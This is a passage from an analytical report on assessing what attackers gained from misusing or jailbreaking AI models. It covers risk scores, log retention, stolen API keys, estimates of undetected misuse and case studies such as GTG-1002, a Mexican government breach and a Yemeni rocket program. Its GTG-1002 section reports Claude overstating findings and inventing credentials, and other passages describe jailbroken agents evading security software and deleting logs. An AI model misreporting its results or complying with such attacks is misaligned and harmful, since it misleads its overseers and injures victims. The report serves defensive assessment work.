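Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. In the study, 560 accounts (67 percent) used it to develop malware and 84 percent used it to evade defenses, while only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement. Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, and TechTarget reports that less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. This suggests that attackers mostly gained speed and scale rather than methods new to the field. But a technique common among professionals may still be new to the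 person who asked for it, and the catalogue does not record what each user already knew.

ATT&CK also has no entry for an AI agent that chains the stages of an attack by itself. The Chinese espionage campaign used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that the study rated low-risk. An assessor can use the mapping as an index to the case, but should not measure the attacker's gain by the number of techniques listed.

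### The AI Risk Enablement Score

To rank the accounts, Guru and colleagues devised the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the sum of three parts:

- **Threat (0–35 points)** covers how clear the actor's intent is, their technical skill, other intelligence about them and their efforts to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability (0–35 points)** covers the model's capacity to enable the requested harm and the riskiness of the interface. Programmatic access and coding agents score highest because they can automate actions.
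- **Impact (0–30 points)** covers actual or potential consequences, using scores from safety classifiers and the judgment of investigators.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they want the score to register someone who has built working malware but has no known victim, or a beginner who produces a dangerous tool by accident. They acknowledge that the resulting score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

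Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found only weak links between the score and two traditional signs of a dangerous attacker. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, excluding the points given for skill itself. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with risk. Each factor therefore accounts for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation. Skill also made little difference to how many techniques an actor used. The least skilled actors used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

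Guru and colleagues conclude that skill, interface and breadth are weak predictors of how much uplift a model might provide. The evidence doesn't support this, because the score does not measure uplift. For example, two hypothetical attackers could both score 60. An experienced criminal with obvious intent gets 33 points for threat, 15 for vulnerability and 12 for impact. A beginner whose intentions are unclear gets 10, 32 and 18. The beginner may have gained far more from the model, but their totals are the same. Skill may even raise the score while reducing uplift, since an expert who could have written the malware alone gains less from having a model write it, other things being equal.

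The interface points have a similar weakness because they reflect what a tool could do, not what it did in this case. About 80 percent of the actors used Claude Code, so the points barely distinguish most accounts. The study also found that actors limited to the chat interface had risk profiles statistically indistinguishable from those of actors limited to other interfaces, even though the formula gives chat fewer points.

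Part of the score also comes from an AI model, Claude, which rates each actor's technical skill from their prompts and tool use, including whether their tools are custom-made. If Claude wrote those tools, some of the apparent skill may be Claude's. When the researchers removed the skill grade, the ranking barely changed and the top six actors stayed in the same order. This possible error matters more when assessing a single attacker, because that assessment depends heavily on what the person could do alone.

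The most serious limitation is the lack of a comparison group, so the study does not measure what similar attackers achieved without Claude, or what these attackers could have done with other tools. It also includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose records were detailed. If skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection, the correlation with skill among all attackers could be quite different from 0.28. The score seems useful for deciding which cases deserve attention first, which is its stated purpose. Someone assessing how much capability attackers gained would do better to look at the evidence behind the vulnerability part and then ask what else could have provided the same help.

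### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, although they accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

An invented example shows how better detection could produce such a rise. Suppose that each half-year has 1,000 malicious accounts, 500 low-risk and 500 higher-risk. In the first half-year, the developer catches 300 of the low-risk accounts but only 150 of the higher-risk ones, whose users are more careful, so higher-risk accounts make up 33 percent of those caught. The developer then improves its tools for spotting serious intrusions. In the second half-year, it again catches 300 low-risk accounts but now catches 380 higher-risk ones, so the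 higher-risk share rises to 56 percent even though the attackers haven't changed.

For this effect to explain the whole rise, the developer would have to become about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones, within a year. That is a large improvement, so the effect probably explains only part of the rise. Detection can also affect the scores directly, because classifier ratings feed into the impact points and a more sensitive classifier could rate the same behavior higher. More detailed records could raise scores too, although the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, which is some evidence against this.

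The study also found that attackers' use of Claude for finding accounts inside a compromised network rose 8.9 percent, while their use of it for phishing fell 8.6 percent. This shift would appear if attackers were using AI deeper inside their targets' networks, but also if the developer had become better at catching people who do so. Applying the same detectors and scoring rules to the stored records from both halves, where those records survive, would help to separate the two explanations.

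### Privacy limits on log review

Investigators who examine logs have to read private conversations, many of them from people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. The people in the logs may not be the developer's customers. Xiaomi, the Chinese technology company, replayed its own users' sessions through Claude to generate training data. Those sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, all of which an investigator looking into Xiaomi's conduct would see.

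Removing personal details can damage the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* withholds the conversation logs for an entire dataset of cyber agents because a few contained personal information that the researchers could not anonymize without distorting the data. In a damage assessment, a name or server address may be what links two sessions, so it is safer to redact a copy and restrict access to the original.

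Some of the work doesn't require readable text. Park and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep numerical fingerprints of sessions in everyday storage, with pointers to the originals, instead of raw prompts. The developer would delete the fingerprints of harmless sessions before those of flagged ones. The researchers also describe BinaryShield, a system that lets separate AI services share privacy-preserving fingerprints of prompts they have flagged. This could help one service search for an attack that another has found, without either sharing its users' conversations.

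Fingerprints are still sensitive, because they can encode the writing habits of a person or a team. Park and colleagues therefore advise developers to restrict access to them, keep them only briefly and avoid comparing them across organizations without explicit rules. A fingerprint can suggest that two sessions are related, but an assessor must read the answers to learn what the attacker received.

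A reasonable compromise is to search the logs widely with automated tools and let people read only the sessions that give specific grounds for suspicion, recording who opened each one and why. This protects most users' privacy, but it works least well against attackers who split a task across sessions. Each session may look harmless, so investigators may have no grounds to open it.

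## How much misuse do the logs miss?

A developer searching its logs can miss misuse because some records expire before anyone looks at them, and others are held by a cloud provider or filed under an innocent customer's name. The logs also omit misuse in which the attacker used another company's model or ran an open-weight model privately. An assessor who treats the logs as complete will therefore tend to underestimate what the attacker received.

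### Expired and missing records

Developers delete most prompts and answers on a schedule that depends on the product and the customer. The table below combines three Anthropic help pages (*How long do you store my data?*, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*) with OpenAI's guidance for users of its API, the interface that connects customers' software to a model. Under "zero retention", the developer does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing the request.

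| Product | Normal retention of prompts and answers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if automated systems flag a violation, and up to 7 years for the classifier scores |
| Anthropic's API, most models | Up to 30 days | Zero retention by agreement; longer to enforce the usage policy or comply with the law |
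| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for businesses | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for eligible companies' internal applications |
| OpenAI's API, most features | Up to 30 days | Zero retention for approved customers; longer if the law requires it or to protect others from harm |

Some campaigns last longer than 30 days. One hacker's intrusions into Mexican government systems lasted about seven weeks, from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. If a developer that keeps logs for 30 days had started to investigate on the last day, it would have lost the logs from almost the first three weeks, except for anything its safeguards had flagged.

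That exception biases the evidence, because flagged conversations can be kept for two years while those the classifiers missed are deleted on the normal schedule. The older the incident, the more the remaining logs consist of conversations the classifiers caught, but the assessor mainly needs the ones they missed.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may be detectable only when automated systems compare many requests, which they can't do if the requests aren't stored. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

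*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, did not run its verified tests because it would have had to expose its private questions. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model during a legal review, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

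OpenAI, by contrast, kept zero data retention for its frontier models. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The company reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction with its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leave the stored conversations in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems scan them there. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November 2026. It sends warnings that contain no prompts or answers to the customer's security team. No one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations.

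This should catch more misuse than zero retention did. But a developer may now learn that something serious happened without being able to read what the model provided. The assessor then depends on the customer to share the text, and a customer whose own security failed may be reluctant.

### Cloud platforms and resellers

Many businesses reach a model through a cloud company instead of its developer. The 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 applies on those platforms too, but different companies hold the records. Amazon keeps the stored data from use through Amazon Bedrock, and Google keeps the data from use through Google Cloud. Microsoft states that when a model in its Copilot product requires retention, the model's provider, not Microsoft, controls the data. An attacker with accounts on several platforms could therefore leave records of one project with three or four companies, and an assessor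 who asks only the developer will receive only some of them.

Unauthorized resellers can make complete logs look incomplete. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to another model. If the police seized one of these customers' computers, they might find months of what looked like conversations with Claude. Anthropic would have no matching logs, and an assessor could easily assume they had been deleted.

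### Stolen API keys

The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's 2026 collection, whom the company tracks as GTG-50029, wrote a program that searched public software packages for exposed API keys, checked which ones worked, and rotated among them so that the hacktivist's requests blended in with those of the keys' legitimate owners. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the campaign's 42 targets, which included European political parties, media and think tanks.

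Attackers whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014 similarly took AI keys from organizations they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. They are suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. Another criminal, GTG-50020, stole keys from an AI vendor and immediately switched from their own account to the stolen keys. An investigator watching only the original account would have seen the activity stop and might have concluded that the attack was over.

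Stolen keys are hard to spot because an attacker's requests can blend into a large company's normal traffic, especially if the company does security work and regularly asks about software flaws. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes stolen credentials as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. Stolen keys also make it harder to identify the attacker. The worst gap may be a key stolen from a customer with a zero-retention agreement, because the attacker appears to be a trusted customer and the developer keeps no text.

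Nobody has published a reliable count of such cases, but attempts are common. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and it received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). Most came from people or programs looking for exposed models and configuration files or trying stolen keys. The count covers only attempts against one decoy, so it doesn't measure how often attackers get into real accounts or what they obtain there.

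### Other developers' models and open-weight models

Some attackers divide their work among several models. The hacktivist's software was built to compare findings from several models, and the hacker in Mexico used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The companies can piece together the whole attack only if they share records and recognize that their separate users are the same person.

With an open-weight model, there may be no logs to combine. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer sends no requests to its developer, so the only record is on that computer. If the attacker hijacks a model that someone else left exposed on the internet, the server's owner may have logs, but only if they had turned logging on.

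### Estimating the number of unseen accounts

A developer can estimate how many abusive accounts it has missed in its own traffic by comparing the results of two detection methods. Ecologists use this approach, called capture-recapture, to count animals they can't see all at once. Suppose one method finds 60 abusive accounts, an independent one finds 50, and 30 accounts appear on both lists (all figures in this example and its variations are invented).

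The second method found 30 of the first method's 60 accounts, or half. If the methods are independent, the second should also find about half of all the abusive accounts. Its 50 accounts would then be half of the total, which gives 100. The Chapman estimator, a version of this calculation that corrects for small samples, gives slightly less:

(60 + 1) × (50 + 1) ÷ (30 + 1) − 1 ≈ 99

The developer has seen 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different accounts, so about 19 remain unseen. The size of the overlap depends partly on chance, so this estimate is uncertain even if the assumptions hold. An approximate 95 percent interval for the total is 84 to 115 accounts, which leaves 4 to 35 unseen.

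The bigger problem is that two detectors often have the same blind spots. Suppose there are 200 abusive accounts, and neither method can detect 100 of them because they use stolen keys belonging to customers with zero retention. Among the other 100, the first method finds 60, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. These are the same figures as before, so the developer again estimates 99, about half the true total. The calculation covers only accounts that at least one of the methods had some chance of finding.

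A milder form of the problem arises when both methods find careless attackers easily and careful ones rarely. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance. With the same 100 abusive accounts but an overlap of 40 instead of 30, the estimate would fall to about 75.

Some errors push the estimate up instead. False alarms rarely appear on both lists, so they make the overlap look too small. The overlap also looks too small when the developer is counting attackers and doesn't notice that two accounts belong to one person. The developer should confirm the cases and group each person's accounts before doing the calculation. A classifier and tips from outside investigators make a better pair of methods than two classifiers trained on the same examples.

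Even a good estimate gives only the number of unseen accounts, not what their users obtained. The 19 unseen accounts may have received nothing useful, or one of them may have received the most dangerous answer the model gave. Their users are probably more careful than the ones the developer caught, so an assessor shouldn't assume that both groups gained the same amount on average.

### What finding nothing proves

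Developers sometimes search their logs after a jailbreak becomes known and find no misuse. How reassuring this is depends on the search. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reviewer reads 3,000 sessions chosen at random from 2 million and finds no misuse. If a share *p* of all sessions involves misuse, the chance that the sample contains none of them is (1 − *p*)^3,000. This chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is about 0.1 percent, or about 2,000 of the 2 million sessions.

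A quick way to estimate this upper bound, as a share of all sessions, is to divide three by the number of sessions in the sample. To lower the bound from 2,000 sessions to 20, the reviewer would need to read 100 times as many sessions, or 300,000, and one attacker can still do serious harm in 20.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes misuse every time. If the reviewer recognizes only half of it, the bound doubles to 4,000 sessions. If an attacker has split a task into harmless-looking parts, a reviewer who sees single sessions might recognize almost none of them as misuse, and the sample would then provide almost no information about how much of this misuse occurred.

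A targeted search, which looks only at suspicious sessions, is more likely than a random sample to find rare misuse. But if it finds nothing, the developer can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of misuse, as they could with a random sample. The developer can partly make up for this by planting known examples of misuse and counting how many the search finds.

Within days of Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards and published screenshots. This was separate from the Amazon report that led the US government to restrict the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already publicly available. It added that a wider review of recent usage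 had found no evidence that anyone had circumvented its safeguards to generate genuinely dangerous content.

One point favors the review. The model was only a few days old and Anthropic required 30 days of retention, so very few records could have expired. But the statement gives no number of sessions and does not explain how Anthropic chose them. To weigh it, a reader would also need to know:

- whether the review covered customers who used the model through Amazon and Google, whose records stay with those companies;
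- whether it relied on the same classifiers that a successful jailbreak would have evaded, in which case it would probably have found nothing either way;
- how many known bypasses it would have caught in a test;
- what Anthropic counted as "genuinely dangerous", and whether anyone outside the company checked those judgments.

Without these details, the statement is reasonable evidence against widespread and obvious exploitation in the first few days, but weak evidence that no careful attacker succeeded.

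### Records recovered from attackers

Attackers also keep records, and sometimes leave them where others can find them. In November 2026, researchers at Malbear Labs described an intrusion they named Operation Snowball, in which an AI agent spent over two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organizations hosted on its systems. The researchers had found the attacker's working folder during a routine scan for folders left open on the internet. According to *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026), the folder contained more than 70 session transcripts, along with reports written by the agent.

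The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, whose Chinese developer releases the weights of many of its models. If the operator ran a private copy, the folder may be the only full record of the conversations. The transcripts contain no refusals, so the jailbreak seems to have worked throughout. They also help distinguish the model's contribution from the operator's. The operator mostly sent brief instructions and checked on progress, while the agent changed its approach when security software blocked it and wrote a replacement for a tool that no longer worked.

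The transcripts are less reliable about the results. The agent reported reaching subscriber billing records and a database that Malbear described as holding millions of patient records. Malbear does not say whether the researchers checked these claims with any victim, how much data left the network, or whether the agent got into all 13 organizations. An assessor would need the victims' own records to settle these points.

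The intrusions in Mexico were discovered in a similar way. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the hacker's conversations with Claude accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*. Gambit reported that the hacker accessed about 195 million taxpayer records at the federal tax authority alone. According to a news report that Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks.

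Claims Journal (2026) reports that the hacker's instructions to Claude included deleting logs and command history. If Claude did this on the government's computers, the transcripts of these conversations may be especially valuable, because they could show steps that the victims can no longer see.

The estimate also grew as Gambit studied the material. Early coverage in February 2026 described a campaign of about a month that ended in early January. Gambit's full report, published on April 10, put the campaign's end in mid-February and covered nine government organizations, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Gambit also found that the hacker had used both Claude and GPT-4.1 extensively.

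By contrast, HEAL Security's *Hacker Jailbreaks Claude AI to Write Exploit Code and Steal Government Data* reports that OpenAI had said ChatGPT rejected the prompts that violated its policies. Both accounts can be true, because a model can refuse openly malicious requests and still answer many others that help the same attack. An outsider can check this with recovered transcripts from both models, which neither company could do from its own logs alone.

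Some of the supposed victims dispute the findings. The state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems, and the national electoral institute reported no unauthorized access. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies the case as actual harm despite the denials. But the entry relies on Gambit's report and on expert analysis, and its explanation is labeled as AI-generated, so it adds little independent confirmation.

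More material of this kind appeared in the autumn of 2026. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) describes seven exposed servers that the security company SOCRadar linked to affiliates of two extortion groups. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) describes a jailbroken agent that took over 1,093 servers in four weeks, all running the data-analysis program Metabase.

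These discoveries overrepresent attackers who are careless with their own servers. But such attackers aren't necessarily careless in their prompts, and the discoveries don't depend on a developer's classifiers or retention rules, so they could serve as the second method in a capture-recapture estimate. A developer would take the attackers whom outsiders had found using its model and count how many it had already banned. The Mexican case would probably count as a miss, because Anthropic appears to have banned the accounts only after investigating Gambit's claims.

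## Did the attacker turn the answers into a working capability, and how much of it remains?

Logs can show that an attacker received the code for a hacking tool, but not that the tool works on the systems the attacker wants to enter. An answer becomes a capability only when someone can use it to get a real-world result. The answer may contain errors, leave out a necessary step, or require equipment that the attacker can't obtain. An assessor therefore has to test the answers before estimating how much they helped the attacker, and then work out how much of that benefit the attacker keeps after losing access to the model.

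### Checking whether the answers work

Expert grading is usually the quickest check. Specialists read the answers and judge whether they are correct, what is missing, and whether this attacker could have filled the gaps. In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimated that the models had given mostly clerical help, based on a detailed reading of the exchanges and on the general abilities of the two models involved, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. A model's general ability is useful evidence, but a weak model can still give one correct answer when the attacker needs it.

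Experts can also overrate an answer because they may fill in a missing step without noticing, where a beginner would be stuck. Graders should write down everything they had to add.

A second check is to reproduce the result in an isolated laboratory. For a hacking tool, investigators would build a copy of the target with the software version it ran at the time, then record how many repairs the tool needed before it worked, because a test that depends on their repairs partly measures their own skill. Reproducing a pathogen or an explosive could be as dangerous as the original project, so investigators may have to use harmless substitutes or simulations.

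Simulations can make software look more capable than it is if the conditions are too easy. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested whether models could write software that guides a simulated drone to a vehicle. Claude Opus 5's software hit a parked, brightly colored car on 80 percent of launches. The rate fell to 47 percent when the car moved at road speed and to 8 percent when its color gave little contrast. No model's software could consistently hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle. Anthropic also acknowledges that for battlefield engineering "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware".

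Victims can often confirm a break-in from their own records. For example, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. The company could check this claim against its record of commands sent to the chargers. Finding no traces is weaker evidence, because the attacker may have deleted them or the victim may never have recorded them.

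The attacker's later sessions can also show whether the answers worked. If the attacker pastes in an error message, something probably failed, while a request to adapt a tool for a second target probably means the tool worked on the first. The French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug an attack on WordPress websites, including a test setup, in a single session, and the attack then succeeded against at least four sites. If the attacker doesn't return, it is harder to tell what happened, because the code may have worked, or the attacker may have given up or switched to another model.

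### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The 2025 Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic tracks as GTG-1002 shows that much can remain uncertain even when a developer has extensive logs. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic validated "a handful of successful intrusions".

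The operators had built a program that gave Claude tasks and tracked progress. A human entered a target, and Claude mapped its systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. Humans approved the main escalations: attacking a live system, using stolen credentials to go deeper into the network, and choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the human spent five to twenty minutes on review.

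SC Media puts the success rate at roughly 10 to 17 percent, which would mean three to five of the 30 targets. It suggests that the victims' defenses may have worked well or that the AI-driven approach may have had significant limitations. This rate doesn't show how much Claude helped, because nobody has published how often the same group breaks into similar organizations without it.

Anthropic based its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", according to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2025). Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model was analyzing stolen material instead of writing explanations for a person to read.

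This is good evidence of automation, because nobody can type several commands a second. It is much weaker evidence for a particular percentage, which depends on what you count. In the two examples above, the human contributed between 1 and 14 percent of the combined working time. The human share would be close to zero if you counted requests, and much larger if you counted important decisions. The examples also leave out the time people spent building the framework.

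Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check its results, and an assessor has to do the same. If a summary by Claude in the log lists 50 working passwords (a hypothetical figure), the assessor should look for the login attempts and their results before counting any of the passwords. The same caution applies to the agent's unconfirmed claims in Operation Snowball.

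Security researchers criticized Anthropic's report soon after it appeared. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as server addresses, that organizations can search for on their own systems. He added that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had information-sharing agreements with. Sharing them privately probably helped those partners defend themselves, but it didn't let the public check the report.

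Some researchers and AI practitioners went further and called the account "made up" or overstated, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers doubts about the estimate of Claude's share of the work. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution. Anthropic executive Logan Graham later repeated the 80 to 90 percent figure to members of Congress, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, but that doesn't make the estimate more certain.

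The accusation that Anthropic invented its account seems weak, because the company had notified affected organizations and coordinated with authorities, who could have contradicted it. The complaint about missing detail is much stronger, especially for the percentage, which nobody outside the company can recalculate.

### Why the share of work is not uplift

Even an exact percentage would not measure uplift. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. The campaign relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and an ordinary network scanner can send many requests per second without AI.

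Suppose two groups each carry out an intrusion that takes 100 hours of work, and Claude does 90 of those hours for each group (invented figures). The first group already has scripts that could have done 80 of the 90 hours, so Claude saves it ten hours. The second has no scripts and nobody who knows how to do the work, so it could not have carried out the intrusion without Claude. Claude did 90 percent of the work in both cases, but the second group gained far more.

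Klein's estimate that the campaign would otherwise have taken "a team of about 10 folks" is closer to a measure of uplift, because it compares Claude with an alternative. But we still don't know what these attackers would have done without Claude. A state-sponsored group may already employ ten suitable people, in which case Claude freed them for other operations. A lone criminal who could never have hired such a team would have gained more from the same help.

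Klein also told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system, and that humans did it. This makes Claude's contribution smaller, but it also makes the ban less reassuring, because the attackers may be able to connect their framework to another model.

### The guided rocket in Yemen

It is often easier to tell whether a physical weapon worked. The weapons cell in northern Yemen that Anthropic tracks as GTG-87001 had three programs: a guided rocket with a flight computer of the kind found in phones, a multi-stage ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which would coast to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. The cell ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

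These plans are evidence of what the cell wanted but don't establish what it could build. Only the rocket is known to have reached a field test. The Associated Press's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) reported the test as a failure, which Anthropic inferred from the cell's quick return to Claude for a diagnosis.

GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026) describes the cell as the first non-state group publicly known to have used a commercial AI coding agent on this scale in place of engineers, aiming to improve the accuracy and range of ballistic missiles. The cell did use Claude for engineering work, but nobody has shown that any of its missiles became more accurate or flew farther.

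The failed test may still have helped the cell. A flight can reveal faults that a simulation misses, and an engineer who finds the cause can fix both the rocket and the simulation. Claude's contribution to the diagnosis could therefore matter more to the estimate than the failure itself. The request for help is also unusually good evidence that the cell had tried its software on real hardware.

### Placing progress on a scale

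The "systems engineering V", one of two common ways engineers describe how far such a project has come, is a diagram of the stages of development. Down the left side, the team breaks the requirements for the whole system into requirements for smaller parts. It writes or builds those parts at the bottom, then combines and tests them up the right side, ending with the complete system. Anthropic mapped the Yemeni cell's work from the breakdown of requirements through integration and testing.

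NASA developed the Technology Readiness Level scale, which runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system that has worked in actual use. The table groups the levels and lists what an assessor might look for after a jailbreak.

| Level | Usual meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic principles, a concept, then a proof that the critical idea works | Research questions, calculations, a first simulation |
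| 4–5 | Components work together in a laboratory, then in realistic conditions | Code running on real circuit boards, records of bench tests |
| 6–7 | A prototype works in realistic conditions, then in operational ones | Flight data, video of field tests |
| 8–9 | The finished system passes its tests, then works in actual use | Repeated successful tests, production records, recovered weapons |

Anthropic used this scale for the Russian freelancers' drone swarm. The freelancers had loaded software onto development boards and tested it with a simulation. On that evidence alone, those components would be at about level 4, with no proof that a complete swarm could fly. The Yemeni rocket is harder to place. Its makers attempted a level 6 or 7 test, but a project reaches a level by passing the test, so a cautious assessor would put the whole rocket no higher than level 5. Some parts, including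 the open-source autopilot, may be more mature.

The levels describe how mature the project is, not how much the model helped. If the Yemeni cell had a working rocket body before it opened an account, Claude did not help build it. An assessor should estimate the level when the attacker first used the model and when access ended, then check the logs for the model's part in the change. The difference between the two levels can't serve as a score, because the steps are unequal. Getting from a simulation to laboratory hardware may take a few weeks, while getting from one successful flight to a reliable weapon can take years.

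### What a ban leaves behind

The Yemeni cell's offline simulation toolkit runs without Claude or commercial engineering software such as MATLAB, so the cell can keep testing design changes after the ban. But the cell has lost the model that wrote and reviewed its code, and will probably progress more slowly unless it finds another model or hires engineers.

This division is clearer in software built for the Malian state intelligence service. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, relied mainly on the model to engineer a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. According to Anthropic, the platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile operators. It can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number without making users provide the court order that Malian law requires for certain records.

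The platform runs on the customer's own computers, and a local AI model writes the dossiers. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended Claude's help with design and programming but did not affect the deployed system. The platform may still become less useful if the phone networks change and nobody updates it. An assessor should estimate the value of the finished platform separately from the value of the upkeep the consultant lost.

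A large part of what an attacker gains from a jailbroken model can be help keeping its malware working. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until it went undetected. If the group loses such agents, it still has the latest version, but defenders can learn to recognize that version, and the group has to find another way to revise it.

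Stolen access can outlast the tool that obtained it. Evidence in the GTG-1002 case suggests that the operators handed their access to victims' networks to other teams. Banning the original accounts would not remove those teams from the networks. The ShinyHunters affiliates created new keys and login sessions inside victims' systems so that they would keep their access if the victims changed the stolen credentials. The French-speaking hacktivist altered one victim's backups, so restoring the website from them would have reinfected it.

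An attacker may also keep knowledge of flaws that nobody else has found. GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators probably based in Changsha, ran what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. Claude examined the software of security products and network devices, identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested the code on laboratory copies. The operators added the exploits that worked to a private collection. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, or flaws unknown to the manufacturer, in one month.

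A flaw that Claude proposed may turn out not to exist. But the operators used their own laboratory to confirm several flaws in a major security product, and they had working exploits for several families of devices. They also tried to use exploits against the same kinds of devices at government organizations. A ban stops this group from using Claude to find more flaws, but the group keeps everything it has already collected.

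The skill an attacker retains is the hardest part of the remaining capability to measure. Two of the GTG-10007 operators were computer science undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. They may have learned a lot by directing this research, or Claude may have done the parts that would have taught them most. Anthropic observed that the ShinyHunters affiliates often left the details to AI and may not have understood the networks they had entered. Attackers who work this way probably retain less skill than those who ask for explanations and correct the code themselves.

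Attackers can, however, save the model's findings. GTG-10007 kept a growing knowledge base and standing instructions, which another model might be able to use. An assessor should therefore check which files the attacker saved, as well as what the attacker seemed to understand.

### How quickly the gain fades

A private collection of flaws loses value as manufacturers discover and repair them. The best-known estimate of how long this takes comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), in which RAND Corporation researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined more than 200 zero-day exploits. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. In a typical collection, outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of the flaws within a year.

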